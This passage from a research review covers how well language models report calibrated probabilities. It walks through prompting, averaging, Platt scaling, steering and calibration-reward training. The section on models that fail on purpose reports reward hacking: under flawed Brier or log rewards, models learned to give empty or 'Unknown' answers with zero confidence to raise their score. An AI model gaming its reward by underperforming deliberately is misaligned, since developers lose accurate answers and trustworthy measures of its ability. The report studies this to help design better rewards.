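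Models may respond more strongly to a stated answer than to a fact that implies one. This would fit Jhang's finding that "someone said" moved estimates almost as much as a plain fact. A direct test would give the same model the same contrary information once as a fact and once as the opinion of a source accurate enough to make it equally strong evidence.

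## What improves the numbers without retraining the model?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can reword the question, average several answers, correct the answers using past outcomes (recalibration), or do part of the calculation in ordinary code. With an open model, they can also alter the activations. Averaging is the most dependable of these methods. Recalibration can improve the estimates much more, but it requires outcomes from similar questions.

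### Rewording the prompt

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model forecast 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved after its training data ended. The control prompt simply asked for a probability, and the other 37 changed or added an instruction. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, depending on the model. These are the results for eight of the prompts:

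| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Give a probability (control) | – | 13.4 points |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Earn a tip for a perfect forecast | +0.006 | 16.0 |
| Avoid favoring round numbers | +0.011 | 14.1 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
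| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, only the bottom two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which did not account for differences between questions and models, showed small but significant benefits from three prompts, including the two about frequencies.

The Bayesian prompt told models to start with a prior and update it after each new piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without actually doing it. A Brier score equals 0.25, plus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%, minus the average amount by which they lean towards what happened. In the published averages, the Bayesian prompt raised the squared distance from about 0.036 to 0.063, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in the score. The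 forecasts moved further from 50% but, on average, leaned no further towards what happened. One likely reason is that the models received only the question, so any "new" information was already in the model and may have been included in the prior.

The tip prompt promised $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, with the tip falling to nothing at 50%. This wording rewards extreme forecasts whether or not they are right, so it's unsurprising that forecasts moved away from 50%.

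A second experiment tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt helped in the main analysis. One prompt, written by superforecasters, has the model estimate odds conditional on related statements. It made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023.

All of these models are about two years old, but newer tests of prompting aren't much more encouraging. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from 50% on EDB-Bio, calibration improved modestly but ranking got worse. Zeng and Zhang's prompts warning against anchoring had little effect.

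### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging has a mathematical guarantee that prompts lack. For any set of answers to one question,

average Brier score of the answers = Brier score of their average + variance of the answers.

The variance can't be negative, so the averaged answer never scores worse than the mean score of the individual answers, though it can score worse than the best one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs of a forecasting agent on whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The answers averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The site didn't display the name, so the average scored 0.32, compared with about 0.36 for a typical run. Averaging removed the scatter but not the mistake that most of the runs shared. One run found that the site uses static map images,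 which people rarely update, and its answer of 28% scored 0.08.

If a model's answers to the same question have a variance of σ², averaging K of them lowers the expected Brier score by σ² × (1 − 1/K). Five answers therefore give 80% of the possible gain and ten give 90%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.1 with news search ten times on ForecastBench questions. Averaging the runs cut the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to about 0.142. By the formula, unlimited runs would have cut it by about 7.3%.

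The errors that remain are the ones that the answers have in common. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general result for numerical estimates. If N estimates have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

In that study, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.95. At 0.80, averaging ten estimates reduces the variance by just 18%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that affects every estimate equally.

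Consulting different models helps only a little because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By the formula above, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though the paper's own estimate is 1.3.

### Recalibrating on past outcomes

If a model's probabilities are consistently too low or too extreme, an analyst can learn a correction from past forecasts with known outcomes. The most common one is Platt scaling:

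corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b.

The analyst chooses the a and b that give the past forecasts the best logarithmic score. An a above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, an a below 1 pulls them towards 50%, and b shifts all of them up or down. In terms of odds, the formula raises the original odds to the power a and multiplies the result by e^b.

Suppose fitting to past outcomes gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.69, so e^b is about 2. The correction then takes the square root of a forecast's odds and doubles it. A forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25. The square root is 0.5, and doubling that gives odds of 1, so the corrected forecast is 50%. The same correction raises 50% to 67%, leaves 80% unchanged and lowers 90% to 86%.

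The corrected forecasts stay in the same order as the originals whenever a is positive, so Platt scaling can't improve the AUROC. On EDB-Bio, Igoe and colleagues found that it cut the untrained models' calibration errors by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9, while the AUROC barely changed. Platt scaling also can't correct a forecast of exactly 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, unless someone caps the forecast first. That matters for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave a confidence of 100 on most of Dai and Wang's questions.

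Scaling helps much less with forecasts of world events. Yuan, Alur and colleagues fixed a at √3, which changes 70% to 81%, and GPT-5.1's Brier score got 1.7% worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that this kind of Platt scaling is equivalent to a standard method for making a group's average forecast more extreme. It helps if forecasts are too close to 50% and otherwise makes them worse. Fitting the correction to outcomes instead can improve forecasts only a little if they are already fairly well calibrated. Murphy did this and found small gains for Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

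A correction can also fail when the questions change. Suppose a model gives a typical hypothesis in EDB-Bio's drug data a probability of 9%, which is how often such effects occur naturally. Because half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true, Platt scaling fitted to it would multiply the model's odds by about ten, raising 9% to 50%. A laboratory that applied this correction to randomly chosen genes would expect half of its experiments to succeed, but only 9% would.

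### One factor for every update

Platt scaling also changes how far a model moves when it reads new evidence. The shift b applies both before and after the evidence, so it cancels out of the difference:

corrected update in log-odds = a × original update in log-odds.

If a model doubles the weight of every result, an a of 0.5 fixes all of its updates at once. But a single factor can't fix updates that are wrong relative to one another. Suppose a model moves by 6 decibans after any supporting result, although strong results deserve 9 and weak ones deserve 1:

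| Result | Correct estimate from 50% | Model's estimate | After scaling with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| Weak | 56% | 80% | 67% |

The scaled model still can't distinguish strong results from weak ones. If its estimate moves in the wrong direction, scaling only makes the mistake smaller. The value of a that best corrects the final probabilities may not be right for the average update, because it also compensates for errors in the prior.

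### Making related forecasts agree

Recalibrating each forecast separately won't remove contradictions between them, and the fixed correction that Yuan, Alur and colleagues tried made some contradictions worse. When they instead replaced each set of forecasts with a nearby set that satisfied the rules of probability, all the contradictions disappeared and the Brier score improved by 2.8%.

Training a small second model to revise related forecasts together gave a larger improvement and left GPT-5.1 unchanged. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version. GPT-5.1 answered them all, and the second model read GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning. This cut the Brier score by 9.3% and the measures of contradiction by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because it might show which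 of two contradictory probabilities is wrong, which the second model can't tell from the numbers alone.

### Calculating the update outside the model

Another approach is to have the model judge each piece of evidence and have a program combine the judgments. One such system, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), never shows the model all the evidence at once. The model gives a prior in one request, unless the program can calculate it from historical data. Each further request contains the question and a single piece of evidence, and the model says which answers the evidence supports or opposes, and how strongly. The program converts these labels into likelihoods using a fixed table, then applies a version of Bayes' rule.

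For questions where several options can be true, strong support for an option initially means that the evidence has a probability of 0.85 if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. From a prior of 30%, one such piece of evidence raises the estimate to 71%, and a second independent one raises it to 93%.

But if the second item is a news article that repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 71%. A program that multiplies the ratios counts the same evidence twice, and a third copy would raise its estimate to 99%. LEAP therefore has the model identify the source behind each item and keeps only one item per source. It also repeats each request and reduces an item's weight if the answers disagree.

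Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared LEAP with asking the same model to read the same evidence and forecast in one pass. They ran the most detailed comparison on 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One pass with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
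| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The one-pass method with two answers used about as many tokens as LEAP, so extra computation doesn't explain LEAP's lead. Without grouping, LEAP's calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158, which suggests that double counting matters a lot. All the calibration errors are rough estimates, though, because there were only 60 tasks.

On the full set of 347 tasks, LEAP improved the Brier score from 0.274 to 0.210 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.297 to 0.192 for Grok 4.20 Fast. It improved the score slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5 but didn't improve it for DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. More than half of the tasks were research questions with fixed answers rather than forecasts.

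The experiment is also weak evidence that LEAP's updates are the right size, because halving or doubling the strength of all the likelihoods changed the Brier score by only about 0.01. A system that starts from a few labels such as "strong support" also isn't designed to distinguish a likelihood ratio of 1.2 from one of 1.4.

### When explicit updating does worse

Murphy found the opposite with a stronger forecaster. The agent searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it writes down a probability, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. The model chooses each new probability by its own judgment. Keeping these notes improved the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those of GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it also cut the standard deviation between runs on prediction-market questions from 9.4 points to 3.0.

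Murphy then replaced the model's judgment with an explicit update:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios).

To estimate each ratio, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate request, if it weren't. The program added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second. Ratings of 7 and 4, for example, give a ratio of 7.5 / 4.5 = 1.67. Asking the model directly for the ratio worked worse, because its answers were too large and often on the wrong side of 1.

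The tempering coefficient α is meant to reduce double counting. If five articles repeat one report, an α of 0.2 gives them the total weight of one report. It works like the a in Platt scaling but doesn't change the prior. With an α of 0.35, the ratio of 1.67 counts as only 1.2 and moves an estimate from 50% to 54.5% instead of 62.5%. Unlike grouping by source, tempering reduces the weight of independent evidence as much as that of copies.

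These are the results on 80 questions, with Murphy's scores converted to ordinary Brier scores:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Best explicit update (α = 0.35) | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| Model's own judgment | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The explicit method did worse even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing α using the same 80 questions. In one variant, the best α was zero, so ignoring the evidence worked better than using the model's likelihoods. Part of the gap may come from the choice of model, since Gemini 3 Flash supplied the likelihoods, while the main version of the agent runs on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

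Different baselines help reconcile the two studies. LEAP was compared with cheap models that read everything in one pass, while Murphy's explicit update was compared with an agent that already forecast well. A model's own judgment can also make up for bad likelihoods, as in the earlier example of updates cut to 40%. Calculating the update outside the model clearly makes sense when the likelihoods are known, as in ProteinWorld. For news, nobody has yet shown that this beats a strong model's judgment.

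### Steering stated confidence

A researcher with access to a model's activations can change the model's stated confidence in its answers. Miao and Ungar first use the accuracy probe described earlier to predict, before the model answers, how often it will be right. They then add a "steering vector" to the activations as the model writes its confidence, which pushes the number towards the probe's prediction.

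To find the vector, they asked the same questions with 11 different notes that encouraged high or low confidence. They took the model's average activations when it stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Adding more of this vector raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence ranged from 18% to 86% across the strengths they report. They measured the average effect of each strength on a separate set of questions, then used those measurements to pick the strength most likely to produce the target for each new question.

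The "average error" below is the gap between a question's average stated confidence and the share of 50 attempts that the model got right:

| Model | Calibration error, before → after | Average error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 20.2 → 10.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 40.0 → 9.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 36.9 → 11.8 points |

These are large gains, but the comparison favors steering. The probe learned from questions with known answers, while the unsteered numbers got no correction. Platt scaling on the same questions and always stating the model's average accuracy would both have been fairer baselines. An engineer who only needs a number could use the probe's prediction directly. Steering makes more sense when the model has to state its confidence in its reply to a user. Miao and Ungar use one request to solve the problem and steer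 a separate one that states the confidence, because steering a reply that did both reduced the model's accuracy.

### Which method for which fault

| Method | What it needs | Fault it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Text only | None reliably | Nearly everything |
| Averaging | Several answers | Random variation | Errors that the answers share |
| Platt scaling | Outcomes from similar questions | Probabilities that are consistently too high, too low, too extreme or too cautious | Poor ranking and wrong relative weights |
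| Revising related forecasts together | Related questions and a small trained model | Contradictions | Relationships that nobody listed |
| Calculating the update in code | A likelihood for each piece of evidence | Faulty arithmetic and, with grouping, double counting | Wrong likelihoods |
| Steering | The model's activations and questions with known answers | Stated confidence that doesn't match the internal signal | Mistakes in the internal signal |

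## Can models be trained to report calibrated probabilities?

Retraining can make a model's stated confidence closely match its accuracy on the kind of question used in training, but the match is looser on other questions. Even a model that forecasts well after training can give new evidence too much or too little weight.

### A reward for confidence as well as accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

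reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the best policy is to state the true chance, which scores p² on average. Since p² grows with p, answers that are more likely to be right still score higher. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

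Other combinations of accuracy and calibration can reward deliberate mistakes. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model expects −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right. Writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence earns zero, which is better. A logarithmic penalty has the same problem even when right answers earn a point, because the penalty has no upper limit. The expected reward for an honest report is then

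p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 50%, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a surely wrong answer with zero confidence again does better. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report under four schemes:

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
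| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had too little information to answer. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

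| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
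| Six other sets | Trained on correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness is an easy baseline to beat because its Brier score equals its error rate, as it would if the model reported 100% confidence every time. A model with RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA could get a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235 by always reporting 62%, so RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only a modest improvement. The classifier, a second model of the same size trained to judge whether the first model's answers are right, is a stronger baseline and nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA. RLCR's advantage was larger on the other datasets, though its average error of 21 points is still large.

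RLCR's reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. RLCR models write a short analysis of what could be wrong before they state a probability. Without that analysis, their calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects fell by 1.6 points. A variant first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%. Damani and colleagues found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against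 this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, independently trained three models with RLCR on mathematics. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR roughly halved each model's calibration error on other subjects, from about 0.5 to between 0.20 and 0.28. It also lowered mathematical accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, but by 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

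Their own method lowered the calibration error further, to between 0.16 and 0.19, and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The model also states its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model is penalized for any gap between its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, it is penalized for confidence in the reasoning. With these penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If both had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a downward bias that offsets the models' overconfidence.

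### Models that learn to fail on purpose

A model can learn to exploit a badly designed reward. When Damani and colleagues trained an already accurate model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, and so did its Brier score, for which zero is perfect. They also tried correctness minus the log penalty as a reward. On an artificial guessing task, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, but on HotpotQA the same reward caused no collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

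*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a general test for such rewards. Suppose a scheme gives a reward of f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, and stating the true chance p is always the best policy. As p rises, an honest model's expected reward changes at a rate of f(p) − g(p), which must not be negative. Since f should rise with confidence and g should fall, it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are stated with zero confidence. RLCR just passes because both earn zero, but doubling the Brier penalty makes it fail because the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one still earns zero.

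The paper also reports gaming on ordinary questions. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, after training with each reward:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
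| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two intermediate schemes reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions. This fits the theory that a model scores better by failing deliberately when its chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier penalty, or below about 65% with the log penalty. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

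However, models don't always learn to give wrong answers when the reward favors doing so. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, both schemes reduced accuracy to almost zero. On an easier set, doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy, even on the hardest third of problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time and should have gained by failing. A developer who tests a faulty reward on only one set of questions may therefore miss the flaw.

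Developers can still use a logarithmic penalty if they shrink it to about a fifth of its size, which kept accuracy normal in these experiments. The paper also recommends keeping confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%, because even the smaller penalty can reward failure when confidence is below that range.

Rewards that make honest reporting the best strategy can still leave a bias if they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. A model that learned perfectly would be calibrated anyway, but the paper found that real models tended to err on the side with the smaller penalty. A developer could use this bias deliberately when one kind of error is more harmful.

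### The habit of stating high confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. In Wang and colleagues' work, the models rarely stated confidence below 50% before training, and this slowed their learning.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but says "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "30%" in the other one. Saying "30%" earns 0.42 more on average. But the push that training gives to each number is

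(how often the model says it) × (its expected reward − the model's average reward),

which is only 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.004 here. If the model said each number half the time, the push towards "30%" would be about 25 times as strong. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question during training. With a 1% habit, 72% of such batches would contain no "30%" at all.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for each right response and 20% for each wrong one. The average target across all 50 is then 40%, the same as the success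 rate. The examples include equal numbers of each target value, so the model is trained on the whole scale. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

With Qwen3-8B, adding this stage before RLCR lowered the average calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematical benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the mathematical benchmarks and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the others, and accuracy rose slightly. Adding the stage also improved the results of four other kinds of confidence training.

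The initial habit seems to limit learning but not prevent it. RLCR's AUROC stayed flat during the training run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely. Across the mathematical benchmarks, however, RLCR without the extra stage had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

### A negative result on learning from repeated samples

A simpler method also failed because of a shortage of low confidence. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one attempt how often it would be right in ten. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set the confidence target for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with that target. Setting these targets requires an answer key because they measure accuracy, not just agreement among the ten answers.

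Cacioli registered the plan and criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data. The plan excluded questions where the most common answer was wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, and left a training set in which most targets were 95%. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points, which meant stopping under the registered criteria.

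Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. But the new model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, because the ten attempts had usually been all correct or all wrong. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% when it said 95%, so it had learned to sort its answers but not to give calibrated probabilities. Platt scaling could correct most of the miscalibration, but not restore the 7.5 points of accuracy that the model lost. The result also needs replication, because Cacioli chose this change after seeing the planned version fail.

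### Does calibration training correct updates?

The three Ibis0 models of Igoe and colleagues offer the most direct test. All are versions of Qwen3-30B trained on the biological hypotheses in EDB-Bio, with varying amounts of evidence. Two were trained by reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, one with written reasoning and one without. The third, the classifier, outputs a number directly and was trained on the logarithmic score. None needed a separate reward for correctness, because the benchmark supplies the hypothesis and a model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer.

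The classifier was the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. The two reinforcement-trained models were better calibrated, with an error of 0.032 on a bin-free measure, compared with 0.066 for the classifier. After training, the model that reasoned did marginally worse than the one that didn't.

The classifier's updates were much worse than its forecasts. Its β, the ratio of the justified update to the actual one, was 0.41, compared with 0.89 for the reinforcement-trained model without reasoning and 0.13 for that same model before training. If both trained models raised an estimate from 50% to 80%, the evidence would on average justify 64% for the classifier and 77% for the reinforcement-trained model. However, β ignores results that left an estimate unchanged.

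The classifier was also inconsistent in other tests. Its estimate was about 1 deciban higher when a strong supporting result came first than when it came later, a larger order effect than before training. When it read a supporting result and its mirror image together, its combined update was wrong by 4.2 decibans, compared with less than 1 deciban for each of the two reinforcement-trained models.

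A model can forecast well and still update badly, because small errors in its probabilities hardly affect its score. For example, a result with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move a model from 50% to 54.5%. If the model stays at 50%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.045², or about 0.002. Training on outcomes therefore does little to correct how a model weighs weak evidence. A developer who needs accurate small updates could train the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one result, and score the change in its probability between them.

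### What carries over to new subjects

Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two of the three biological collections and tested it on the third. Calibration carried over but discrimination did not. The classifier had apparently learned a suitable range of probabilities, but not which hypotheses in the new collection should get high ones. Measured by Brier score, it kept 70% of the full model's performance on the drug data but only 26% on the genetic studies of people.

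Even the transfer of calibration may be less impressive than it sounds. Half of the hypotheses in each of the three collections are true, so a model could look calibrated on all of them by learning to keep its estimates near 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Testing the same models on a collection where a tenth of the hypotheses are true would help show whether they learned to do this.

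Ibis0's probabilities did help to choose experiments. For each possible experiment, a program prompted the model to report how its estimate would change after simulated results, then picked the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The program's first choice provided 0.155 bits of information on average, about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by a model prompted to pick directly. When prompted to pick directly, Ibis0 did no better than the other models.

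That figure probably overstates the benefit. The researchers measured information by how much the classifier's own uncertainty fell, which exaggerates the information gained if the classifier overreacts to results. The method also had an advantage because it used Ibis0's estimates to choose the experiments. When measured by the probability assigned to the truth, it did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose.

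### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

Developers can also train a model to imitate a program that updates its probabilities correctly, instead of training it on outcomes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with an artificial flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which one the user wanted. Flights differ in four features, such as price and number of stops, and each of 624 simulated users has fixed but hidden preferences. The program that the model imitates starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each of the user's choices.

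They trained one copy of each model on the flights that users actually wanted, and another on the ideal program's recommendations, including its mistakes. This table shows how often each recommended the right flight after five rounds, when random guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the ideal's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
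| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal program reached 81%, and human participants 47%. Training on the ideal program's guesses works better than training on the right answers, even though the guesses are often wrong, probably because the right answers are noisier. After one round, the user's next choice depends partly on preferences that the conversation hasn't revealed, so it is partly unpredictable, whereas the program's guess depends only on what the model can see. With unlimited data, training on the user's true choices should lead to the same probabilities, because the logarithmic score is proper, but the model learns less from each example.

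The skill carried over to related tasks. Gemma's accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% before training, 53% after training on true choices and 66% after training on the ideal's guesses. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The benefit was less clear with 500 human users. The untrained models did well from the start by relying on common preferences such as low prices, and the trained models clearly beat them only in some model families. But only the trained models improved as they saw more of a person's choices.

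These results all measure choices, and a model can choose the right flight while assigning it a badly calibrated probability. Imitating the ideal program's top choice also doesn't teach a model how close the second choice was. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, found that the same models put more probability on their chosen flight than the ideal program did. Training a model on the ideal program's probabilities for every flight would better test whether this method can produce calibrated updates.

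### Looking inside the trained models

Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the ideal program's guesses agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Its errors were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the ideal program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

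They used probes to look for the quantities in Bayes' rule. From around the 15th of the model's 42 layers, probes could approximately recover the ideal's beliefs before and after the latest choice, and the change between them. The probes worked best on the version trained on the ideal's guesses, less well on the one trained on true choices, and hardly at all on the untrained model. Their failure on the untrained model suggests that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves.

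A model may contain such information without using it, so they also changed the beliefs directly. They averaged the activations from 500 cases with a strong preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended this pattern into the model's activations in another conversation. To pass the test, the model had to change its recommendation if the new belief would change the ideal's recommendation, and keep it otherwise. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the version trained on the ideal's guesses passed 77% of the time, and the version trained on true choices passed 52% of the time, close to chance. Random patterns of the same size had almost no effect.

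The two versions seem to differ in both their beliefs and how they use them. Giving the version trained on true choices the other's beliefs raised its score from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%. In another test, a program read each version's beliefs with a probe and calculated the best recommendation from them. For the version trained on true choices, this raised agreement with the ideal from 69% to 78%, so the model wasn't using all the information it had encoded. For the version trained on the ideal's guesses, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so its remaining errors come mostly from imperfect beliefs or from the probe's imperfect reading of them.

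Even this version doesn't seem to update one step at a time, as the ideal program does. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the flow of information so that the model had to pass its beliefs from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. It fell only to 68% when the model instead had to gather evidence from all rounds at once. Several models seemed to treat records of coin tosses the same way.
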